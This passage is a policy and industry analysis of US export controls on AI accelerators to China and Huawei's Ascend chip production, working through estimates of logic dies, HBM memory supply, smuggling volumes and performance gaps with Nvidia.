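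BIS did not ban the rental itself. Since 2009 it has taken the view that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule therefore regulates the chips that go into the data centre and later changes in their use. An operator that already owns accelerators needs a licence if it starts to provide that much computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software social media companies use to choose what each person sees.

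The rule also requires licences for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. A third change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to persuade a foreign foundry that their chip needs no licence.

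The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters were then unsure which older requirements still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS had to confirm that a company with a Chinese parent still needs a licence for advanced chips even when it takes delivery outside China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That requirement dates from November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

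None of the four changes in BIS's summary withdraws the January policy on the H200. An approved company may still apply to own H200s in mainland China, and BIS will judge the application case by case, as it will for a data centre in Malaysia that wants to rent such chips to the same company. So the rule does not explain why Nvidia stopped shipping.

### Three million H200s on paper

McGuire's scenario assumed that China would buy three million H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Measured in H100 equivalents, they would have been more than six times China's total legal purchases from 2020 to 2025. The scenario was meant to show what was at stake, and actual deliveries were far lower.

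Nvidia gave its sales in dollars, so the number of chips depends on the price. The only recent price on record is the 437,350 yuan per H200 that a Chinese university accepted in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is roughly $62,000 at about 7 yuan to the dollar, so $2.4 billion would buy about 39,000 chips. But the university was buying in a shortage, when sellers in mainland China were quoting about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip server, and Nvidia itself surely received less. At the $20,000 to $32,000 per Hopper chip implied by early 2025 estimates of DeepSeek's fleet, the same amount would buy 75,000 to 120,000 chips.

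| Assumed price per H200 | H200s for $2.4 billion | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 (university purchase) | about 39,000 | 1.3% |
| $32,000 (DeepSeek's reported server costs) | 75,000 | 2.5% |
| $20,000 (Amodei's estimate) | 120,000 | 4% |

The lower half of this range fits best with the report that several companies had received about 10,000 chips each. The top of the range is an overestimate if the $2.4 billion included other equipment or H20s, which are also Hopper chips.

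The January rule would have ruled out sales of three million H200s to China in any case, because its 50 per cent cap would have required Nvidia to ship six million for use in the United States first. The production figures that McGuire cites imply that Nvidia made about 2.3 million AI chips of all kinds in 2024 and about 900,000 Hopper chips in 2025. If all 3.2 million had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have allowed China about 1.6 million. To sell China more, Nvidia would have had to persuade Americans to buy more H200s when they could have bought Blackwell chips instead.

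The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are harder to account for. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips have already arrived, even though Beijing has yet to let them in. They can hardly be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would put their price at no more than $4,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded them as sales, or it may have sold them to server manufacturers elsewhere and counted the revenue there. The 600,000 figure may also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous sources.

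If it is right, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to mainland China's computing power by approving the imports. That is more than Chinese companies gained from all their legal purchases between 2020 and 2025. But if the ten approved buyers divided the stockpile equally, each would get 60,000 H200s, less than a quarter of what McGuire estimated that xAI had in Colossus when he wrote.

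## How many accelerators can China make?

Huawei probably finished about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, with the combined computing power of roughly 550,000 H100s. That is more computing power than Chinese customers gained from all the foreign accelerators they bought legally between 2020 and 2025. But to make the Ascends, Huawei was using up two stockpiles of foreign parts that it cannot easily refill. Most of the high-bandwidth memory came from South Korea, and TSMC in Taiwan had made many of the logic dies.

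An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, and whichever runs out first sets the total.

### Logic dies

The controls bar Huawei from ordering dies from TSMC, and they bar SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded the first restriction by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers, the discs from which foundries cut dies, through a shell company called Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. Its Ascend 910B accelerator uses one of these dies, and the 910C uses two.

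TSMC's dies may have been enough for every Ascend made in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used fewer than 2.8 million. SMIC could still have made some of them, and Patel and colleagues include SMIC's dies in their count. But McGuire thinks it possible that TSMC made the vast majority or even all of them. He points out that the Ascend 950, Huawei's design for 2026, has a lower rated performance than the 910C, which is odd for a successor unless the factory has changed.

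SMIC has to make its dies with older lithography machines, which print a fine pattern in several passes, a slow process that spoils many dies. The Dutch company ASML can still sell China machines capable of 7-nanometre work, and Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American restrictions six months late or never. Chinese companies use these delays to stockpile equipment. Huawei is also building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost none in 2022.

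Yield is the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on Ascend dies had risen from 20 to 40 per cent within a year and that the target was 60 per cent, according to TechPowerUp. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to catch a defect. If defects fall at random with a density D per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

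The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres, so a yield of 40 per cent implies about 0.0014 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, a die of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for the 950, would have a yield of 58 per cent. A standard wafer also holds about 140 of the smaller dies instead of 80, so SMIC would get about 82 good dies from each wafer instead of 32. Each smaller die does less arithmetic, but the wafer would still provide about two thirds more computing power. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason Huawei switched to smaller dies.

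Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They concluded that the supply of logic dies would no longer limit Huawei's production. Their forecast may be too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise this capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

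Phone chips are made on the same production lines as AI chips. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Yu Chengdong, a Huawei executive, has since acknowledged that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* ("Huawei's AI chips are selling out", 2026). Still, even a third of the lower capacity figure, 20,000 wafers a month, would supply about a million 910Cs a year, assuming 32 good dies per wafer and allowing for packaging losses.

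### The memory stockpile

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China received 13 million stacks in total from all suppliers, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Buyers had months of warning from press reports that the rule was coming, and Samsung had stock to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator companies.

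The number of accelerators that a stockpile can support is

accelerators = stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

Each stack in the stockpile holds 16 gigabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and so needs eight stacks, while a 910B has 64 gigabytes and needs four. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of packages work.

| Stockpile | If all of it goes into 910Cs | If all of it goes into 910Bs |
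|---|---|---|
| 10 million stacks | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 13 million stacks | 1.3 million | 2.6 million |

The realistic total is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 2 million Ascends. Huawei did not get the whole stockpile of 13 million high-bandwidth memory stacks, and since late 2024 it has made more 910Cs than 910Bs, which use about half as many stacks each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 it had used about 1.5 million in 300,000 910Bs and 6.1 million in 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs, which would bring the total to about 1.2 million Ascends. Patel and colleagues give a higher figure of 1.6 million 910Cs because they divide all 13 million stacks by the eight in each chip and assume no packaging losses.

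The controls restrict packaging less than any other step, and China has large, experienced packaging companies. But a failure at this stage destroys good parts. At a yield of 80 per cent, every working 910C uses up ten stacks of HBM and two and a half logic dies on average. 910Cs were scarce in 2025 partly because joining two dies in one package is difficult, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News.

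Some HBM kept reaching China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied it inside non-functional chips. Because the rule exempts packaged memory, a buyer could import such a chip and remove its HBM. The distributors' revenues later returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believe the trade stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the volume by assuming that unusually high revenue at the two distributors came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. The result is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025, but Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, since a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons.

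### Why the estimates for 2025 differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Kessler did not explain what he meant by capacity, which might cover only what Chinese factories could make from scratch and leave out any Ascends that Huawei assembled from TSMC's dies. He also spoke before the summer, when Huawei's output improved considerably, according to Bloomberg's sources.

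Press reports of 300,000 to 400,000 count finished accelerators, but they don't all cover the same models. The Financial Times described a plan for about 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Bloomberg's 300,000 covered only 910Cs, with 200,000 for customers and 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly some state projects. Bloomberg's sources also expected up to a million dies across the whole Ascend line, including dies already in inventory. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000 of those. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, Huawei would finish about 700,000 accelerators, close to the highest estimates.

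McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the work of Patel and colleagues, estimated 2025 production at up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the HBM shortage. Yet in their September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 finished Ascends for that year and called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They also estimated that Chinese-made HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but in 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier estimate or mistaken the year. The 1.5 million dies agree with the article, since 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs contain 1.46 million dies.

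| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | 200,000 at most | "Production capacity"; treatment of TSMC's dies unclear |
| Financial Times, in TechPowerUp | about 400,000 | Finished 910Bs and 910Cs, as planned |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | about 300,000 | Finished 910Cs only |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | up to 1 million | Dies for all Ascends, including inventory |
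| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished Ascends of all types |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Finished Ascends of all types |

The estimates still conflict, because 1.46 million dies is nearly 50% more than Bloomberg's upper limit. The last two estimates are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data on memory production. Even so, 800,000 is the best available figure, because it comes from the most detailed account of the parts and fits what Huawei has said since. In September 2026, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from 910Cs, according to Huxiu. If each is a full system of 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any that customers installed in smaller systems.

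McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario for 2025 had been 800,000 Ascends, which he called double the highest public estimate. His main point still holds, because even that many would have equalled only about 5 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year.

### Production in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 because the foreign HBM was gone. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends, perhaps only 300,000, but could have made more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited memory. The White House apparently looked at estimates closer to the 5 million figure. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China, officials who favoured selling H200s to China had seen estimates that Huawei's capacity for 910Cs would reach "a few million" in 2026. That is plausible for the logic dies, but Huawei had far too little HBM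 to finish so many chips.

Huawei then found a way to make accelerators without HBM. The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. The Chinese company CXMT already makes LPDDR in quantity. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing users' requests, the stage of a reply where slow memory matters least. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option in 2025 as unsuitable for leading language models.

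Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, worth about 880,000 H100e. It adds up the accelerators that each source of memory could support:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
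| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM accounts for only 240,000 of these accelerators, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted for CXMT. But they underestimated how many accelerators Huawei could make without CXMT's HBM.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of it is a target from the spring. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs in 2026, with mass production starting in April and full shipments in the second half. If SMIC does need eight months to process a wafer, a wafer started in May would not yield finished Ascends until January 2027.

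Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests a lower number. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders from Chinese technology companies, according to Tom's Hardware. At the early-2026 price of about 60,000 yuan ($9,000), 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.7 billion. At the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, 320,000 of them would add $6.4 billion. Those two products would bring in about $13 billion, more than the forecast, without counting any 910Cs. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the higher number but doesn't disprove it, because orders may have grown since the forecast and Huawei keeps some accelerators for its own cloud.

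By autumn the memory shortage had pushed up prices. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950PR cost a little over 80,000 yuan. The two accelerators have the same logic dies, so most of the threefold price difference probably comes from the memory.

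Huawei gave no production figure in October. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said only that Ascend supply fell far short of Chinese demand, and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. That casts doubt on the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory. If they are delayed until 2027, the total for 2026 falls to about 1.26 million Ascends, or 760,000 H100e.

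Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960DT, faces the same problem. Huawei plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM for the chip. Huawei researchers will present their own HBM design at a conference in February, with twice as many data connections as the newest standard. But a conference paper is far from mass production, so the request to customers is better evidence of supply in 2027.

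### Chinese memory alone

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output of accelerators with HBM depends mainly on CXMT. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times what it was a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But part of the increase came from high prices, and most of what CXMT makes is ordinary memory. It planned to start mass-producing HBM3, the generation that the H100 uses, in 2026. Analysts put it three to four years behind the leading memory companies, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*.

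The controls have slowed CXMT less than they might have. Patel and colleagues complained in September 2025 that the United States had not put CXMT on the Entity List, though the company had expected to be listed and had stockpiled years' worth of equipment. Some of the best machines for stacking memory are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Japanese suppliers still sold the tools that make the vertical connections through each stack.

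Epoch AI projects how many accelerators Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75 per cent of the output at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei's production rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

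The early years of this projection depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each wafer rate only in December, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 result by three quarters. The projection also leaves out accelerators like the 950PR, which already provide about three times as much computing power as those with Chinese HBM. Huawei's published plans include no further models of that kind, but the company could change them if the shortage continues.

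Epoch AI then tests whether smuggling could make up the difference. It estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers a trade of that size implausible.

Even a much smaller memory trade could affect whether China reaches hundreds of thousands of accelerators. In Epoch AI's scenario, $40 billion of memory supports about 10 million H100e, so $1 billion supports nearly 250,000. The same sum would buy only 31,000 to 50,000 Hopper chips at the prices people estimated for DeepSeek's fleet. If smugglers spent the $1 billion that Amodei thought they could hide on memory, and SMIC could supply the logic dies, Huawei would gain a couple of hundred thousand H100e. HBM probably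 costs well over $15 by now, which would reduce that figure, but memory would have to cost five times the scenario's price before finished Hopper chips were the better purchase.

The limits loosen further after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where Chinese companies devote about 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of that year as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI describes this estimate as far rougher than its others because nobody has published specifications for the accelerator Huawei would be making by then.

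### Cambricon and the other Chinese makers

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators but not the only one. Cambricon, a Beijing company whose chips are popular with ByteDance, hoped to sell 300,000 in 2026, according to McGuire. Its best chip at the time, the Siyuan 590, had about 80 per cent of an A100's performance, so 300,000 of them would equal about 75,000 H100e. Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX also design accelerators.

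Other Chinese chip companies need the same foundry capacity and memory as Huawei, so making more of their chips can mean making fewer of Huawei's. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent in the summer of 2026, and MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80 per cent. If that holds for 2026, the other companies would add around 220,000 H100e, bringing the country's total to 1.1 million.

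### Could Huawei supply hundreds of thousands?

Huawei was already supplying hundreds of thousands of accelerators when Amodei made his argument. The 507,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 were worth at least 170,000 H100e, and output in 2025 was about three times that. Two estimates for 2025 are lower. Kessler's limit comes to about 150,000 H100e at most, and the Financial Times' figures come to about 180,000. But Kessler's limit is hard to reconcile with the supply of parts, and the Financial Times' figures describe a plan, not a count of what Huawei made. Huawei's chips were not weak or scarce enough to hold China as a whole to tens of thousands of accelerators.

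Huawei's accelerator production in 2024 and 2025 relied largely on TSMC dies and Samsung memory that better enforcement would have kept out. Weak enforcement doesn't explain the supply expected in 2026, when the 950PR alone should provide several hundred thousand H100e using a logic die from SMIC and memory that China can make itself.

Amodei's own premise was about millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and it may still hold. It would fail if Chinese factories produced a million H100e by the end of 2027 without TSMC's dies. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 540,000 H100e of 950PRs and 950DTs, all with dies from SMIC. If Huawei matched that output in 2027, its two-year total would be slightly over a million. If it delivered only the 950PRs in both years because it couldn't get the HBM for the 950DTs, the total would be about 760,000.

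## How much weaker are Huawei's chips?

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, does half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, so Huawei would have to make about two million of them to supply the equivalent of a million H100s. The H100 began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia now sells much stronger chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

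### The chips on paper

The peak ratings below come from Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman. The arithmetic column compares the 950s with the H100 at 8 bits and the other chips with it at 16 bits, because the 910C has no native 8-bit mode. The last column uses the earlier example of a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes.

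| Accelerator | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Readings of 70 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | no 4-bit mode | 3.2 TB/s | 46 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 2,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 2,000 trillion | 4 TB/s | 57 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | no 4-bit mode | 3.35 TB/s | 48 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 13,500 trillion | 8 TB/s | 114 |

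Huawei's 950 does a third less arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. Nvidia's B300 does about five times as much arithmetic as the 950 by the H100 measure, and nearly seven times as much on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running models.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has more bandwidth than the H100, about the same as the H20, and half as much as the B300. It also does more than three times as much arithmetic as the H20. The 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, has much less bandwidth than any of these chips.

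Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, a dollar would buy 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory bandwidth from either company. But by autumn, Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for the 950DT. If the B300 still cost $40,000, a dollar would buy almost twice as much bandwidth from Nvidia and six times as much arithmetic. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so Huawei can charge more than this comparison would justify.

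### Why they are weaker

SMIC's best mass-production process, the 7-nanometre-class N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million, so a designer using it can put roughly twice as many arithmetic units on a die of the same size.

Huawei also put less silicon into the 950, probably to improve yields. Its two logic dies have a combined area of about 800 square millimetres, down from about 1,330 in the 910C. The area fell by 40 per cent but arithmetic performance fell by only a third, so Huawei gets slightly more performance from each square millimetre than before. The H100's single die has almost the same area as the 950's two, at 814 square millimetres, but delivers twice the arithmetic performance. The B300 has about twice as much silicon as the H100.

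Besides density and area, Epoch AI mentions clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units as reasons for the gap. Huawei also used some of the 950's area to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascends apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward when the data is scattered. Nvidia's chips run many small threads that can each fetch their own data. The 950 supports both methods, which should make it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips.

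### Paper and practice

DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and found that it performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100 (McGuire; Blablová and Rahman). At that rate, the 653,000 910Cs in the highest production estimate for 2025 would be equivalent to about 390,000 H100s, compared with about 500,000 based on the chips' specifications.

Neither account says what task DeepSeek ran, and it is unclear what the 60 per cent refers to. Blablová and Rahman take it as a share of the H100's theoretical peak, which would mean the 910C reached about 80 per cent of its own peak. But they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 70 to 75 per cent of its peak. It would be odd for Huawei's chip, which has less mature software, to come closer to its peak than Nvidia's. If DeepSeek meant 60 per cent of what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C reached 56 to 60 per cent of its own peak.

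Much of the loss probably comes from software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them adapt their programs.

Software can make a very large difference to a chip's output. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which two programs ran AI models on the same type of Nvidia rack. At the same speed per user, one program produced nearly five times as much text per chip as the other.

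### Who trains on Chinese chips?

Unreliable software is a bigger problem in training a model than in running one, because training requires thousands of chips to work on one job for weeks, and a single failure can interrupt them all. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI reports this in one sentence and doesn't say what went wrong, so the fault could have been in the software, the chips or the links between them.

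Other developers have succeeded on a smaller scale. In January 2024 iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a year later it followed with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has trained models on several thousand Ascends. But Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent had been trained on Western hardware.

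In September 2026, leading Chinese developers were still training their models largely on Nvidia chips and using more Chinese chips to run them, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also said training in China often relied on American chips.

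DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg says the chips will run DeepSeek's models, which does not mean they will train them. Similarly, DeepSeek could run V4 on Ascends without having trained it on them. The US official's unexplained statement about DeepSeek and Blackwell chips, however, was about training.

### Huawei's answer is to connect more chips

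Huawei's Xu acknowledged that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but was confident that Huawei could compete by linking many of them, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. In his 2025 speech, he said that chip manufacturing in mainland China would lag "for a relatively long time", so Huawei had to build its systems around the manufacturing processes it could get.

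Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs across 16 racks so tightly that they can work much like one computer. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 accelerators in one rack. Huawei's system has about two thirds more peak 16-bit performance than 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Together, those chips also use about three times as much electricity, based on the power ratings Blablová and Rahman list.

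The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is far larger. The full version, planned for the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets and has the peak arithmetic performance of about 4,100 H100s. Huawei said in September that 950 systems had entered commercial use. However, the one it exhibited in July had only 1,024 chips, according to Dong (董, 2026), in *华为全联接大会* ("Huawei Connect").

Xu said the full SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's coming Rubin system and 6.7 times the computing power. He counted each Nvidia die as a chip, but the Rubin system's 144 dies make up only 72 accelerators, so Huawei would be using about 114 times as many accelerators. By Huawei's figures, then, one Rubin accelerator has about as much computing power as 17 of its 950DTs.

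### Slower paths between distant chips

In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes per second, even when all 72 are sending at once. This requires a network that can carry about 32 terabytes per second from one half of the chips to the other. To do the same for 8,192 chips, each sending 1 terabyte per second, a SuperPoD's network would need to carry about 4,100 terabytes per second, which would take an enormous number of switches and optical links.

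Huawei instead connects its chips in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, sixteen racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, which may be congested. The advertised terabyte per second is only the speed at which a chip can send data into the network. Huawei has not published how much data per second the network can carry between its two halves, so outsiders cannot tell how much slower transfers between distant chips are.

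Nvidia has a similar problem at a smaller scale. Data leaving an NVL72 rack slows to about 100 gigabytes per second per chip, a ninth of the speed inside. But a rack of powerful chips can finish more of the work before it has to send data out.

A large SuperPoD works best when most of the traffic stays between neighbours or consists of very small messages. Many language models contain separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. An operator can spread the experts over many Ascends so that each chip stores and calculates less. According to Huawei, 96 per cent of the messages this produces are two bytes long, so a low-bandwidth link does little harm. Training is usually harder to arrange this way, because chips across the whole cluster must repeatedly combine large amounts of data.

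Huawei argues that its systems help with training too. Yang (杨, 2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* ("Huawei's Wang Tao speaks at Huawei Connect 2026"), reports the company's claim that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of conventional servers. In a Huawei simulation, building the cluster from systems of about 4,000 chips multiplied the share of peak performance in use by 2.75. But if communication takes 40 per cent of the time, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take up at least 64 per cent of the time, or the new system to save time in other ways. The simulation also compared Huawei's systems with eight-chip servers, which are much easier to beat than Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

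Linking chips makes them more useful for large jobs but doesn't increase their peak computing power. If Huawei makes the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, they will fill 39 SuperPoDs and leave none for other customers.

### Will the gap reach 17 times?

The gap was narrowing until 2025. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chips were about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but three times as powerful by mid-2025. Their 2025 comparison used the 910C, which has TSMC dies, not the weaker 950 that followed.

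McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI forecasts a ratio of 17.5, which matches the gap in 4-bit performance between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35,000 trillion operations per second, and Huawei's 950, at 2,000 trillion.

Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chip, the 960. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Both were previously due in the fourth. Huawei's 2025 specifications give the 960 twice the performance of the 950, which would cut the gap with Rubin to about nine times. The gap might be smaller still for the 960PR, whose 4-bit performance is double what was expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in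 next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, the forecast of 17 therefore looks too high for the best chip it will sell in 2027. The forecast may still be about right for the chip that most customers can get, because Huawei has been asking buyers of the 960DT to supply their own HBM. A 960 would only just match Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit arithmetic, more than four years after the H100 began shipping.

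Huawei's new 960 system links 4,096 chips and should provide as much 8-bit performance as the full 8,192-chip version of the 950 system. Huawei had promised a 960 system with 15,488 chips in its 2025 roadmap. It also announced an architecture called Peerium, which it says can make a million processors work as one computer. So far it is deploying and testing a 256,000-card cluster, according to a company statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

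Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so Huawei would have to double the 960's performance mainly by putting more silicon in each package. But if each chip uses twice as much silicon, SMIC can make only half as many from the same number of wafers, and total computing power would barely change.

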